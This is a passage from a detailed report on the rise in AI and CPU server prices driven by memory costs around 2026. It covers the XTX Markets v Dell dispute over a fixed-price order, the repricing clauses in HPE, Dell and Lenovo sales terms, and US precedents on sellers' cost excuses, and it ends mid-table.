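A tripled price is a 200% increase, so memory alone accounts for about 95% of the increase over that year. For an order placed in the fourth quarter of 2025, it accounts for about 60%. The unnamed source gave no starting date, so the share can't be calculated more exactly. The 44% for flash applies only to servers with their own drives, and many data centers now keep their storage in separate machines.

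The 15% increase calculated for the GPU server is also below the reported 20–30%. Storage, processors and Nvidia's own price increases are more likely causes of the difference than HBM, which probably explains little of it so far. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* cites a TrendForce finding that by early 2026 HBM earned less per wafer than ordinary server modules. Nvidia also pays far less for DRAM than other buyers, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Tom's Hardware.

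Newer GPU systems are more exposed to memory prices. In *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, Mujtaba puts memory, now including HBM, at 26% of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack, up from 9% for the previous generation. Deloitte also estimates that memory makes up about a quarter of the cost of AI server racks. Another doubling of memory prices would therefore add 26% to the cost of a Vera Rubin rack. If HBM contract prices rise in 2027 as TrendForce forecasts, the gap between price increases for CPU and GPU servers may narrow.

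### Why AI companies want CPU nodes

An AI agent's model runs on GPUs and produces each step, such as a command to search a database or test a program. Ordinary software then carries out that step on CPUs and uses memory while it runs. Thousands of agents working at once therefore need many CPU cores and a lot of memory, even if they share the same model. Smaller models can also run on CPUs alone.

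CRN's *HPE CEO Antonio Neri* reports that HPE's finance chief, Marie Myers, said companies are increasingly using traditional servers for agents and for inference (running a trained model). One large retailer runs agents on its own machines to spend less on cloud AI.

These machines also need more memory than most servers. AMD recommends 2,304 gigabytes for a server that runs AI models, 384 for a web server and 128 for a file server. At $1,500 per 64 gigabytes, the memory costs $54,000, $9,000 and $3,000.

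Dell's revenue from traditional servers rose 235% in a year to $15 billion, 杨 reports, and CPU servers for AI inference were the fastest-growing part. These sell for about twice as much as an ordinary company server, so the shift to bigger machines would have raised Dell's average price somewhat even if memory prices hadn't risen. If the average price did triple, Dell sold only about 12% more servers than the year before.

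### Buying less memory

Buyers can lower s by ordering machines with less memory. TrendForce found that since the first half of 2026 cloud companies and server makers had been moving some systems from 96- and 128-gigabyte modules to 32- and 64-gigabyte ones. HPE suggests alternative configurations to customers. Nvidia has halved the memory attached to the CPUs in its Vera Rubin modules. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) attributes this to a lack of supply for 2027. GF Securities, cited in TrendForce News' *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026), emphasizes cost.

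A buyer's loss depends on the workload. AMD's *3 Ways to Keep Your Data Center Refresh on Track* reports tests of a database on a 96-core server with twelve memory modules. The table lists the results alongside the cost of the modules, calculated from the midpoints of CFM's contract prices for February 2026.

| Modules | Total memory | Cost of memory | Database performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 128 GB | 1,536 GB | $27,000 | 100% |
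| 12 × 96 GB | 1,152 GB | $17,500 | 95% |
| 12 × 64 GB | 768 GB | $10,600 | 73% |

The first cut looks like good value, since it saves about $9,500 and reduces performance by 5%. The second saves another $6,800 but reduces performance much more. If the rest of the server costs more than about $12,000, which is likely with a 96-core processor, the middle option gives more performance per dollar than the smallest.

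AMD also halved the memory of a smaller server running four other programs, including a web server and a video converter, and their average performance fell by less than 1%. AMD picked those four because memory doesn't limit them, so the result is a best case. A buyer can cut memory by leaving slots empty, which makes it easy to add modules later, or by filling every slot with smaller modules, which keeps data moving between memory and processor at full speed.

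Even with half the memory, Patel and Wong's CPU server would cost about $18,300 at $1,500 per memory module, 76% more than the full-memory version cost in the third quarter of 2025.

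## XTX Markets against Dell: a fixed price of $549 million in dispute

XTX Markets' lawsuit against Dell provides named companies, a signing date and exact sums, which the November reports lack. Most of the details come from a court hearing in Dublin on June 15, 2026, which the Irish Examiner's *Dell sued over $70m price increase for data centre servers* covers most fully. Much more is public about XTX's side than about Dell's because an XTX director, Cameron Scott Hill, had given the court an affidavit (a sworn written statement).

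### The data center in Kajaani

XTX uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 shares, currencies and other financial instruments. For years it ran its models in rented data centers around Europe. In January 2025, XTX Markets (2025) announced a plan to spend over €1 billion on its own data center complex in Kajaani, a town in central Finland. The firm already had more than 25,000 GPUs, and its chief technology officer, Joshua Leahy, said its need for computing had "outgrown available leasing options".

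The first building covers 15,000 square meters and can supply 22.5 megawatts to the computers in its three halls. XTX ordered 1,680 servers from Dell, which would leave about 13 kilowatts for each. A server with eight GPUs uses roughly that much at full load, so the order could use most of the building's power. If each server has eight GPUs, XTX was buying 13,440 GPUs, more than half the number it had at the start of 2025.

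Castrén & Snellman, the law firm that advised the builder, YIT, puts the first construction contract for the data centre at about €100 million in *YIT Data centre construction agreements with XTX Markets* (2025). The server order was worth nearly five times as much, about €473 million at the exchange rate in the Irish Examiner's article. The largest increase Dell asked for, about €60 million, is more than half the price of the construction contract.

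YIT's *XTX Markets Data Center in Kajaani* gives the first half of 2026 as the planned completion date. If construction was on schedule, the building was almost finished when XTX went to court in June, and XTX needed the servers to fill it. XTX still had its rented data centers, so a delay would have held up its expansion without stopping its research. According to ServerNews' *Квант-трейдеры XTX Markets запустили в Финляндии собственный ЦОД мощностью 22,5 МВт* (2026), the new data center was running by late November, and XTX had moved 717 petabytes of data there in six weeks.

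XTX will need more servers soon because it plans to open a second building in 2027 and a third in 2028. YIT announced the contract for the third in the same week that the Dell case came before the court, as BeBeez's *XTX Markets taps YIT to build third Finnish data center* (2026) reports. Suing one of the few large server makers is therefore a risk for XTX, though Dell also has a reason to keep such a customer.

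### From the agreement to the demand

The buyer is XTX Finland Oy, the subsidiary responsible for the Kajaani project. The seller is Dell Products Unlimited Company, a Dell company in Dublin. They signed the contract in November 2025, when memory prices were already rising quickly.

XTX says the agreed price was about $549 million and that it agreed to pay $5 million above the quoted price to avoid later increases. The accounts differ on whether the $549 million includes this payment. 第一财经's *部分企业AI服务器订单临近交付遭加价* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, describes the $5 million as an extra payment to lock in a price of $549 million. The Irish Examiner's wording could also mean that the payment raised a quote of $544 million to $549 million. This makes little difference to the figures, since the payment is about 0.9% of the price either way.

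The delivery date then slipped by two months, after which Dell told XTX that components had become more expensive and that XTX would have to pay another $62–70 million. In 第一财经's account, XTX had to pay this to receive the servers on schedule. If so, Dell was threatening to deliver late, not to withhold the servers altogether. Dell also suggested that it might ask for further increases under the agreement.

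| | Whole order | Per server | Share of $549 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, according to XTX | $549 million | $327,000 | 100% |
| Payment to avoid increases | $5 million | $3,000 | 0.9% |
| Dell's demand | $62–70 million | $37,000–42,000 | 11–13% |

Dell was therefore asking for 12 to 14 times what XTX says it had agreed to pay to avoid such a demand.

### The suit and the escrow

XTX sued in June 2026. It filed the case in Ireland, where Dell's company is registered, according to Torro's *HS: Kajaaniin datakeskusta rakentava suomalaisyhtiö haastoi teknologiajätti Dellin oikeuteen* (2026), an article in the Finnish newspaper Kaleva that relays a report by Helsingin Sanomat. On June 15, Mr Justice Rory Mulcahy admitted the case to the Commercial Court, the fast-track list of Ireland's High Court for business disputes. Dell consented, but only to the faster procedure. The judge approved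 directions for preparing the case and adjourned it to December.

XTX's barrister, Paul Gallagher, told the court that Dell was now going to deliver the servers and that the dispute was only about the extra money. About $70 million was in escrow, meaning a third party would hold it until the two sides settled or a court decided the dispute. According to 刘, XTX put up the money, which allowed delivery to go ahead.

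The escrow let XTX fill its data center without giving up its claim to the money, and let Dell ship the servers knowing that the surcharge would be available if it won. XTX lost the use of $70 million in the meantime, which at 5% interest costs about $1.75 million over six months, less whatever the account earns. Gallagher said XTX was anxious to get the money as soon as possible.

Waiting for the servers would probably have cost XTX much more. With a surcharge of 13%, a six-month wait for the old price pays off only if a year's use of a megawatt of computing is worth less than about $9 million. Renting that much costs at least $9.7 million a year, even on a five-year contract. Paying would therefore have made sense even for a buyer who was sure that Dell had no right to the money, so a buyer's decision to pay is weak evidence of what its contract allowed. Few buyers could easily copy XTX's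 solution, which requires tens of millions of dollars to set aside and a seller willing to accept an escrow.

The court had not ruled by November 24, according to 刘, who expected it to hear the case in December. The Irish Examiner says only that the case was adjourned to that month. Courts also use such dates to check whether the two sides are ready, so a December date doesn't guarantee a trial or a quick judgment.

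### What each side says

XTX argues that the price was fixed and that it agreed to pay an extra $5 million because it foresaw that components might become more expensive. Scott Hill told the court that the company was shocked to get the demand after that. If this account of the contract is right, rising memory prices are no defense for Dell, since the extra payment was meant to cover that risk.

The Irish Times' *Dell sued by Finnish company over $70m price increase* (2026) attributes the claim of a fixed price to the client, though the headlines can make it seem an established fact. Dell disputes XTX's claims, but the court reports don't specify which parts. It might deny that the price was fixed, or accept that it was and argue that the protection had limits.

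The Irish Examiner reports that Dell said it wasn't willing to lose tens of millions of dollars on the deal and couldn't deliver the equipment on the terms it had thought valid when it signed in November 2025. Dell also said that other customers had gone to other suppliers because of price increases, but had then come back and accepted its new prices. Scott Hill added that Dell had called the situation embarrassing, but this is XTX's report of what Dell said.

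The first two replies explain why Dell wanted more money, but they don't entitle Dell to it. A company that loses money on a contract must still carry it out unless the contract or the law excuses it. The second reply may even help XTX, because it suggests that Dell had considered the original terms binding. But that depends on Dell's exact words, which the newspaper only paraphrases.

Dell may well have stood to lose tens of millions of dollars at the original price. Suppose it had expected a 5% profit on the order, or about $27 million, and its costs then rose by $70 million. It would have lost about $43 million. A surcharge of $43 million would have let it break even, and one of $70 million would have restored its full planned profit. Dell's actual costs and profit on the order aren't public, so nobody outside the case can tell whether the surcharge it demanded would have only covered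 a loss or also restored its profit.

The reply about other customers is good evidence that Dell's new price was close to the market price, since buyers who looked elsewhere evidently found nothing better. It doesn't show what XTX's contract meant, because those customers may have had only quotes, or contracts with repricing clauses. It also supports XTX's position in one respect, because if customers who left had to come back, XTX couldn't have avoided the increase by buying from someone else.

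Dell's strongest argument may be that the contract allows price changes, though the court reports only hint at this. When Dell raised the possibility of further increases, it spoke of making them under the agreement, which suggests it believes some term permits them. If there is such a term, the case is about how it fits with the $5 million payment, and Dell's position is much better than its remarks about losses make it sound.

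### What $5 million could have insured

The 0.9% payment is far smaller than a surcharge of 11–13%, but the two sides agreed on it before anyone knew how far memory prices would rise. In late October 2025, shortly before the two sides signed, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 18–23% in the fourth quarter.

The amount of memory in XTX's servers isn't public. If each has 32 modules of 64 gigabytes, like Nvidia's DGX H100, the order needed 53,760 modules. At Counterpoint's contract price of $450 for the fourth quarter of 2025, they would have cost about $24 million. The table shows how much various price rises would have added and how much of the increase $5 million would have covered. The price for the second quarter of 2026 is an estimate based on TrendForce's quarterly increases.

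| Change in memory prices after signing | Added cost for the order | Share covered by $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter at the forecast rate of 18–23% | $4.4–5.6 million | about 90% or more |
| Two quarters at that rate | $9.5–12.4 million | 40–53% |
| $450 to $927, the price in the first quarter of 2026 | $26 million | about 20% |
| $450 to roughly $1,370–1,490, the second quarter | $50–56 million | about 10% |

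On these assumptions, $5 million was a reasonable price for protection against one more quarter of the increases that TrendForce was forecasting, but far too little for the increases that followed. The servers could contain half or twice the assumed amount of memory, which would change every sum in the table. The general result would probably still hold, because actual prices rose so much faster than the forecast.

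At the prices in the table, the increase in memory prices explains only about 40% of the $62–70 million Dell demanded if Dell bought the memory in the first quarter of 2026, and 70% to 90% if it bought in the second. A rise from $255 to $1,500 per module would explain the whole demand, but $255 was the price in the quarter before the signing, and Counterpoint expected $1,500 only for the quarter after XTX sued. So either the servers have more memory than a DGX H100, or Dell was also passing on the cost of other parts.

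Dell may have included the expected increases in its original quote, in which case the $5 million had to cover only an unexpected rise. As insurance alone, $5 million is a fair premium against a loss of $62–70 million if the chance of that loss is 7–8%. A seller could have believed the chance was that low in November 2025, but it would have been a bold assumption because TrendForce had just doubled its forecast for the quarter.

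Dell could also, in principle, have reduced the risk by buying the memory for this order as soon as it signed. Borrowing $24 million for six months at 5% costs about $0.6 million, so XTX's payment would have covered the interest eight times over. But memory was hard to get that autumn, even for the largest buyers. How far Dell was responsible for its own loss depends largely on whether it tried to buy early, or had the memory and used it for other customers.

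The low premium could help either side in court. Dell could argue that no sensible company would take on a $70 million risk for $5 million, so XTX must have paid for narrower protection. XTX could argue that the premium was reasonable given the forecasts at the time, and that a seller must keep its promise even if it charged too little for it.

### What the court would have to find

The contract isn't public, and its wording matters more than what the two companies have said about it. The first thing to establish is whether the $5 million covered every component until delivery, only certain parts, or only price increases before a certain date.

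| If the court finds that | The likely result is |
|---|---|
| The price was fixed until delivery and no other term let Dell change it | XTX gets the $70 million back |
| The contract had a repricing clause and the $5 million didn't remove it | Dell gets the increase that the clause allows |
| The $5 million fixed the price only until the original delivery date | The cause of the two-month delay becomes decisive |
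| The $5 million covered only some parts, or increases up to a limit | The two sides divide the money |

The delay could have added about $18 million to the cost of the memory for XTX's order if the memory was bought two months later. This estimate assumes 32 modules per server, which would have cost about $50 million in total at first-quarter prices. It also assumes that prices rose 60% in a quarter, about what TrendForce estimated for the second quarter of 2026, which is roughly 37% over two months. If Dell caused the delay, XTX can argue that it shouldn't pay for an increase that on-time delivery would have avoided. If XTX asked for a later date because the building wasn't ready, Dell could argue that XTX should pay for the increase. The court reports don't give the cause of the delay or the original delivery date.

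If the agreement consists of several documents with different terms on price, the court would also need to decide which takes priority. Dell's published terms would matter only if the two sides had made them part of the deal. Emails from the negotiations might show what each side thought the $5 million was for, if the law governing the contract lets the court consider them. The governing law may not be Irish, since companies can agree to have one country's courts decide their disputes under another country's law.

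Even if Dell had a right to raise the price, XTX could still dispute the amount. Dell might have to show when it bought the components, what it paid and how it calculated the range of $62–70 million. The escrow covers the top of that range, but not the further increases Dell said it might ask for. Neither company has said publicly whether Dell has asked for them since June.

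## What the sales terms of HPE, Dell and Lenovo allow

XTX says it negotiated a fixed price. A buyer that hasn't negotiated its own price terms depends on the maker's standard ones. By November 2026, the standard terms of HPE, Dell and Lenovo all let the company raise the price of an order it had already accepted. They differ mainly in whether the buyer can then cancel.

### HPE's letter of February 5

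HPE sells many of its servers through resellers, which it calls partners. On February 5, 2026, Simon Ewington, who runs HPE's partner business worldwide, wrote to them about new terms. *HPE tweaks Ts & Cs to enable price adjustments* (Woodburn, 2026) contains the whole letter. Most quotes would now be valid for 14 days instead of 30, and HPE could adjust the price of server and GreenLake orders until the date of shipment. (With GreenLake, customers pay for hardware as they use it.) Ewington listed exemptions from the 14-day limit for public-sector quotes and those HPE labels B2B and OEM, but none from repricing.

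In return, partners could cancel an order at any time before shipment. HPE has the same right, according to CRN's *HPE Warns Partners Of ‘Price Adjustments’ On Server, GreenLake Orders*. GreenLake orders that HPE accepted before February 4 kept their old terms.

HPE told CRN that it would reprice orders only rarely, and only if there were "material changes to our forecasted increase in commodity costs". This implies that HPE's quotes already included some expected increases in component costs. Suppose HPE expected the memory for a server to rise from $10,000 to $12,000 and based its quote on $12,000. If it then paid $13,000, the surcharge should be $1,000, since the customer had already agreed to pay for the first $2,000 of the increase. The letter contains no such limit, so a buyer would want it in the contract.

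HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, confirmed the policy on the March 9 earnings call. The Stack quotes him describing a "right to reprice existing orders for commodity cost increases between quoting and shipment". In IT Channel Oxygen's *HPE CEO likens post-PO repricing policy to ‘surcharge’* (2026), Neri compares the extra charge to a surcharge. He says HPE tells the customer what the parts cost at the time of the quote and what they cost now, and charges the difference. Ewington had written of "adjustments", which could include reductions, but Neri mentioned only increases.

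HPE said most quotes were "committed for 14 days", so under the new terms a customer's price was more secure before it ordered than afterwards.

### How resellers and customers reacted

Neri said European customers "all understood" the policy. Resellers were more divided. Mike Vencel of Comport Consulting told CRN that HPE had to protect itself. Pat O'Dell, who heads HPE's partner council in North America, said most sizable organizations need more than 14 days to approve a purchase. The problem was worse for GreenLake, which takes three to twelve months to sell, according to CRN's *Partners Concerned About How New HPE Pricing Terms Might Impact GreenLake*. A twelve-month negotiation would need about 26 consecutive 14-day quotes.

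Another reseller, Bob Panos, asked what would happen if the price of a server went up by $5,000 the day before it shipped. HPE answered that the partner and the customer could cancel. Panos thought this a reasonable tradeoff, but canceling doesn't help a customer much if the server is already overdue and every other seller has also raised prices.

The right to cancel helps the reseller even less. Suppose a reseller orders servers from HPE for $1 million and has promised to sell them to a hospital for $1.05 million. If HPE adds 8%, the reseller pays $1.08 million and loses $30,000, unless the hospital agrees to pay more. If the reseller cancels, it breaks its promise to the hospital. *‘Often legally impossible to pass on’* (Woodburn, 2026) quotes Yolanta Gill, chief executive of the British reseller European Electronique, who says partners have to cover the gap between "a fixed customer budget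 and a floating vendor price".

Bob Venero, whose company sells HPE and Dell equipment, wanted manufacturers to share the cost. He told CRN that customers couldn't work with a price that might change on the day of shipment. He praised Dell for being flexible with larger customers, but four months later Dell was in court with XTX.

Cisco followed HPE within days, reserving the right to change the price of a server order until it shipped, Woodburn reports. Ian Foddering of the reseller SHI said customers were already more open to other manufacturers.

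### What HPE gave back in June and August

In June HPE returned to 30-day quotes for new server, storage and GreenLake Flex business. CRN's *HPE Extends Price Quote Validity To 30 Days* reports that Neil MacDonald, who runs HPE's server division, announced the change to applause from 1,700 partners. He said costs were still rising, but more slowly, which fits TrendForce's estimates of memory prices.

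O'Dell told CRN that under the 14-day rule "everything was a fire drill". A price quote that stays valid longer gives a buyer more time to decide, but it doesn't protect the price after the order, and in June HPE kept its right to reprice.

On August 5, HPE gave up part of that right by removing the repricing terms from server, storage and GreenLake Flex deals of less than $1 million, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *‘We’re one of the first’* (2026). 刘 adds that the limit applies to the net value of the order and that the price holds from order confirmation to shipment. Charlie Tunley, who manages HPE's partners in the UK and several other regions, said that HPE had spent months working with suppliers to control its costs and could now offer customers more certainty. HPE also wanted a competitive advantage. Alastair Edwards, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the change a "smart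 move" because other makers' terms were still causing chaos for resellers.

The $1 million limit excludes most large AI projects, such as filling a trading firm's data center. It covers three GPU servers at XTX's price, or about 33 CPU nodes at the $30,300 calculated earlier, so an ordinary company replacing a few racks may well have a protected price. HPE could therefore keep its August promise and still ask for the surcharges that the Financial Times reported in November.

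Liu's November 24 review of the makers' terms lists no later change by HPE. It puts HPE's backlog of AI systems at $6.8 billion at the end of the fiscal third quarter. Orders above the limit presumably make up most of that.

### Dell's terms before and during the shortage

Dell's US website has Commercial Terms of Sale dated November 13, 2026, nine days before the Financial Times report. According to 刘's summary, Dell may change the price of an order, or cancel the order, between accepting and shipping it. The permitted reasons include shortages, higher manufacturing costs, exchange rates and tariffs. Dell has to give as much notice as circumstances allow.

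An earlier version of Dell's *Commercial Terms of Sale*, from 2024, already has part of this.

| | 2024 version | November 13, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Price that Dell may change | The quoted price | The price of an accepted order, until shipment |
| Reasons | Shortages, higher manufacturing costs, "other factors" | Shortages, higher manufacturing costs, exchange rates, tariffs |
| Dell's right to cancel an accepted order | Yes | Yes, for the same reasons |
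| Effect of a separate written agreement | It applies instead | It applies instead |

Dell therefore reserved the right to change quoted prices because of shortages well before memory became expensive. The explicit right to reprice an accepted order seems to be newer, but Dell could have added it at any time between the two versions.

The older wording is ambiguous. Dell could argue that a "quoted price" remains open to change after the customer orders. The buyer could reply that the quote becomes a contract price once Dell accepts the order. The buyer's reading seems more natural, and the newer wording supports it somewhat, since Dell would have had little need to add a right it clearly had.

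Under the 2024 terms, Dell could also, in principle, get a higher price by cancelling an accepted order and offering the same servers again at a new price. A court might not let a seller use a cancellation right this way. The buyer could not cancel an accepted order unless the quote or a schedule to the contract allowed it.

By late 2025 Dell was telling its sales staff that customers couldn't fix a price by ordering early. TechRadar's *Dell reportedly preparing massive price hikes for commercial clients* quotes the internal memo, though the memo was about business PCs.

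The 2024 terms also give the buyer 10 days to report a material error in an invoice. If the buyer withholds the disputed amount and Dell concludes that the invoice was right, the buyer owes interest of up to 1.5% a month, or up to $15,000 on a disputed $1 million.

### Lenovo's clause

Lenovo may adjust a price after a material change in its costs, even if it has confirmed the order or charged the customer, according to the commercial terms that 刘 read. Lenovo's *Terms of Online Sales of Products and Warranty Services* for Australia and New Zealand, which cover servers as well as PCs, similarly let it raise the price "at any time prior to shipment" because of events outside its reasonable control, including a "material increase in component costs". It must notify the customer.

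The clause doesn't define "material", so a buyer can't tell whether a 3% increase is enough. "Reasonable control" gives the buyer a better argument. Lenovo can't control the price of memory, but it has some control over when it buys, so a buyer could object to paying more because Lenovo bought late.

Under the same Australian terms, a customer can't cancel a server order after submitting it, but Lenovo can back out until it ships the hardware, which is when it accepts the order and a contract forms. Another clause sets the amount payable at the total in the order confirmation, which is hard to reconcile with a right to raise it later. These terms are for Lenovo's web shop, which normally limits orders to five machines, so a large buyer would usually have a different contract. But the repricing clause refers to "this Lenovo quotation", which suggests that Lenovo also uses it in individual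 quotes.

Lenovo also excludes liability for delays caused by a material increase in the cost of supplies. Such exclusions usually cover fires, floods and wars. Because Lenovo's also covers higher costs, the company could argue that it may deliver late when parts become expensive, even if it keeps the price unchanged.

It is unclear when Lenovo introduced the repricing clause. TermScout, which reviews commercial contracts, examined one Lenovo contract and found no right to raise prices when costs rise, but that contract may be an older version or cover a different kind of sale. On February 2, 2026, three days before HPE's letter, Lenovo's North American partner chief, Wade McFarland, told resellers about new order deadlines and repricing conditions that also affected servers (Tom's Hardware, *Lenovo alerts partners to looming price hikes on consumer and server products*). HPE may therefore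 not have been the first to make such a change, although IT Channel Oxygen believed it was.

### Which document prevails

When a master agreement, a quote, a purchase order and standard terms conflict, the contract's order of precedence determines which one counts.

Dell has the simplest rule for departing from its standard terms. A separate written agreement replaces them for the purchases it covers. Without one, an individual order can depart from the standard terms if it states the departure and both sides expressly accept it. Dell's *Commercial Terms of Sale* (2024) for India have nearly the same rule. Printing "fixed price" among the general conditions on a purchase order does not fix the price, because Dell's terms exclude the customer's general conditions.

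HPE's *Advisory and Professional Services* (2024), which covers training courses, ranks the legal quote above the customer's purchase order and the standard terms. If a server contract uses the same ranking, a repricing right in the quote would override a fixed price in the purchase order.

Lenovo's documents conflict on whether a separate written agreement takes priority. The commercial terms that 刘 read give it priority. The Australian clause applies "notwithstanding any separate written agreement" and treats such an agreement as amended once Lenovo accepts a purchase order. Under Lenovo's *Terms and conditions* for Thailand, a customer agreement governs the sale, but the quote clause overrides any written agreement.

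A buyer with a signed fixed-price agreement could still argue that Lenovo can't change it through a clause in a later quote, especially if the agreement requires both sides to sign any amendment. Lenovo could reply that the buyer accepted the change by ordering from that quote. The buyer can avoid this dispute by rejecting the clause in writing before it orders.

A master agreement may set discounts, warranties and payment dates without fixing the price between order and shipment. If it doesn't address price changes, it doesn't help the buyer, because there may be no conflict between it and a repricing clause in the quote, and the clause can apply.

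Under Dell's 2024 terms, a customer who buys through a reseller agrees on price and cancellation with the reseller. Dell's own clauses on those points don't apply to that customer.

### One order under three sets of terms

Suppose a company without a master agreement asks for a quote on December 1, 2026, for 40 CPU nodes at $30,000 each, or $1.2 million in total. It orders on December 20, the maker accepts on December 23, and the nodes are due to ship on April 15, 2027. Each node contains $24,000 of memory. If memory rises by 10% before the maker buys it, the order costs the maker $96,000 more, or 8% of the quoted total.

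| Stage | HPE | Dell | Lenovo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on December 20 | Within the 30-day quote | Within the 30-day quote | Depends on the period in the quote |
| Acceptance on December 23 | Price still open | Price still open | Price still open |
| Memory rises by 10% | HPE may add a surcharge; buyer may cancel | Dell may raise the price or cancel | Lenovo may raise the price if the increase is material |
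| Shipment on April 15 | Price final | Price final | Price final |

The HPE column assumes that the cancellation right from February still applies. Under HPE's policy, as the company describes it, the surcharge should be less than $96,000 if the quote already allowed for some increase. Lenovo's Australian terms would stop the buyer from cancelling, as would Dell's 2024 terms unless the quote allowed cancellation.

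If the company instead ordered 30 machines for $900,000, HPE's price would be final when HPE confirmed the order in December, but Dell's and Lenovo's prices could still change until April.

A large order may also ship in several batches. Dell's 2024 terms let the company split one order into separate transactions, so the price of the first batch could become final weeks before the price of the last.

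### What a buyer can negotiate

A fixed price until delivery is the simplest protection, but a seller may refuse it or charge a lot for it. The buyer and seller can also share the risk of a price increase. The table applies several possible terms to the $1.2 million order, which contains $960,000 of memory.

| Contract term | Price if memory rises 10% | Price if memory falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
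| Seller may pass on increases only | $1,296,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Increases only, with a cap of 5% of the order | $1,260,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Memory index, in both directions | $1,296,000 | $1,104,000 |
| Memory index, with each side bearing half | $1,248,000 | $1,152,000 |

An index clause ties the memory part of the price to a published figure, such as a research firm's contract price. The new price is the old price plus M × (I₁ ÷ I₀ − 1), where M is the cost of memory in the original price, I₀ is the index at signing and I₁ is the index on an agreed later date. The index should follow contract prices, not spot prices. An index is easy to check, but the buyer can overpay if the seller bought its memory early or has a price ceiling with its supplier.

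Requiring the seller to prove its cost increase deals with that problem. Neri described the surcharge as the difference between the old cost and the new one, which implies that HPE can calculate it for each order. Memory makers' prices are usually confidential, so an independent accountant could check the invoices and report only the result. The contract also has to state the starting cost, or the buyer may pay twice for an increase that the seller had already included in the quote.

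A cap matters most when prices rise sharply. If memory rose by 50%, the full increase on this order would be $480,000, but a 5% cap would limit the buyer's share to $60,000. Few sellers would accept such a cap without a higher starting price. A wider cap, or one that lets the seller cancel if the increase exceeds it, is easier to get but protects the buyer less.

The buyer's right to cancel is more useful if the buyer gets several weeks' notice of the new price and a refund of anything it has prepaid. The right also helps if prices fall, because the buyer can threaten to cancel and order again. HPE promised in its letter that buyers could cancel until shipment, but undated HPE customer terms on Law Insider's *Common use of Order Arrangements Clause in Contracts* allow it only until production starts. A buyer should therefore have the shipment deadline written into its contract.

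Sellers rarely offer to pass on price drops. Lenovo's Australian web shop is a partial exception, because if the advertised price drops after a purchase, the customer can ask for the difference within seven days of delivery. A large buyer could ask for the same rule, although a seller that has already paid a high price for the memory would have good reason to object.

The contract should also set the date after which the seller can no longer pass on increases. If that date is the planned shipment date, the buyer doesn't pay for price rises during a delay that the seller caused.

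## Earlier court cases on sellers who demanded more than the agreed price

If a seller with a fixed-price contract and no repricing clause asks for more money and the buyer refuses, courts in the United States, England and Ireland rarely accept higher costs as a reason to release the seller from the contract. A buyer that agrees to pay can sometimes recover the extra money later if the seller obtained the agreement by threatening not to deliver. Many of the best-known cases come from the 1970s, when the prices of oil and uranium rose to several times their earlier levels, as memory prices have since 2025.

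### When higher costs excuse a seller in the United States

Almost every US state has adopted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law. Section 2-615 excuses only late delivery or non-delivery, and only if an event has made performance "impracticable" and the contract assumed that no such event would happen (New York State Senate, *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*). It does not give the seller a right to deliver the goods at a higher price.

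The code's official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the law, guide courts but don't bind them. Under comment 4, higher costs alone don't excuse a seller, because a rise in the market is "exactly the type of business risk" that a fixed price is meant to cover. The comment makes an exception for a severe shortage caused by an event such as a war, an embargo or the unforeseen shutdown of a major source.

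Server makers would rely on that exception. The memory shortage is severe, but it came mainly from demand for AI and from memory makers' choice to produce more HBM, and it is debatable whether those causes are enough like an embargo. Under comment 5, the seller must also have taken "all due measures" to secure its supply. A maker that signed an order and then waited months to buy the parts would struggle to prove that.

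Even an excused seller has to deliver what it can and share it fairly. Under Comment 11, when prices have gone up, the seller should in case of doubt favor customers who already have contracts and divide supplies among them regardless of price. A maker with parts for 600 of the 1,000 servers it owes would therefore normally deliver about 60% of each order, and couldn't give all 600 to the customers willing to pay a surcharge. An offer to deliver a whole order for 30% more also undermines the claim of a shortage, since it implies that the seller can get the parts.

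According to the comments, good faith may justify a delay while the seller asks to renegotiate, so merely asking for a higher price isn't a breach of contract.

### Eastern Air Lines against Gulf Oil

In June 1972 Gulf Oil agreed to supply jet fuel to Eastern Air Lines until January 1977, at a price tied to published prices for a type of Texas crude oil. The OPEC countries raised their prices by about 400% between September 1973 and mid-January 1974. US price controls kept the published price of the Texas oil at about $5 a barrel, while uncontrolled oil rose to $11. In March 1974 Gulf told Eastern to pay more or lose its fuel within fifteen days.

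A barrel makes about 40 gallons of jet fuel, so the $6 difference came to 15 cents a gallon, as much as Eastern was paying for the fuel. Eastern bought 100 million gallons a year from Gulf, which made the difference $15 million a year.

Eastern Air Lines sued Gulf Oil after Gulf demanded more than the contract price for fuel. Twelve days after the demand, the two sides agreed to a court order requiring Gulf to keep supplying fuel at the contract price until the case ended. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida made the order permanent in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. Gulf Oil Corp.* (1975).

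Gulf lost partly because it couldn't prove its costs. Its witnesses could not calculate how much the company spent to make a gallon of jet fuel. Gulf put its average cost of crude at about $9.50 a barrel in 1974, but this included profits that its subsidiaries made by selling oil to one another. Gulf recorded the crude it produced in the United States at about $2.44 a barrel in its books. It had also earned record profits of about $800 million in 1973 and over $1 billion in 1974.

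The judge added that even great hardship wouldn't have excused Gulf, because it could have foreseen the trouble. Gulf knew that Middle Eastern supply was unstable and that US price controls kept changing, so it could have written a contract to protect itself even without predicting the embargo.

A server maker that signed in November 2025 is in a similar position on foreseeability. Memory prices were already rising, though TrendForce's forecasts were far below the increases that followed. A maker that signed in the spring of 2025, before the rise began, has a better argument. Server makers should find it easier than Gulf did to prove their costs, since they buy their memory from other companies. But a maker would have to show what it paid for the parts in the disputed order, which may be much less than the market price on the day of delivery.

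Eastern also had a stronger claim to delivery than most server buyers would. Gulf supplied a tenth of Eastern's fuel, and the judge expected "chaos and irreparable damage" if the supply stopped. A trading firm whose new servers arrive late can keep trading, so a court might leave it to claim damages instead. But in Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum, from late 1973, an English judge temporarily ordered a supplier to keep selling gasoline during a shortage to a company that had no other source.

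### How large an increase has to be

No fixed percentage makes a contract impracticable, but the American cases give some idea of the scale.

| Case | Increase in the seller's costs | Did the court excuse the seller? |
|---|---|---|
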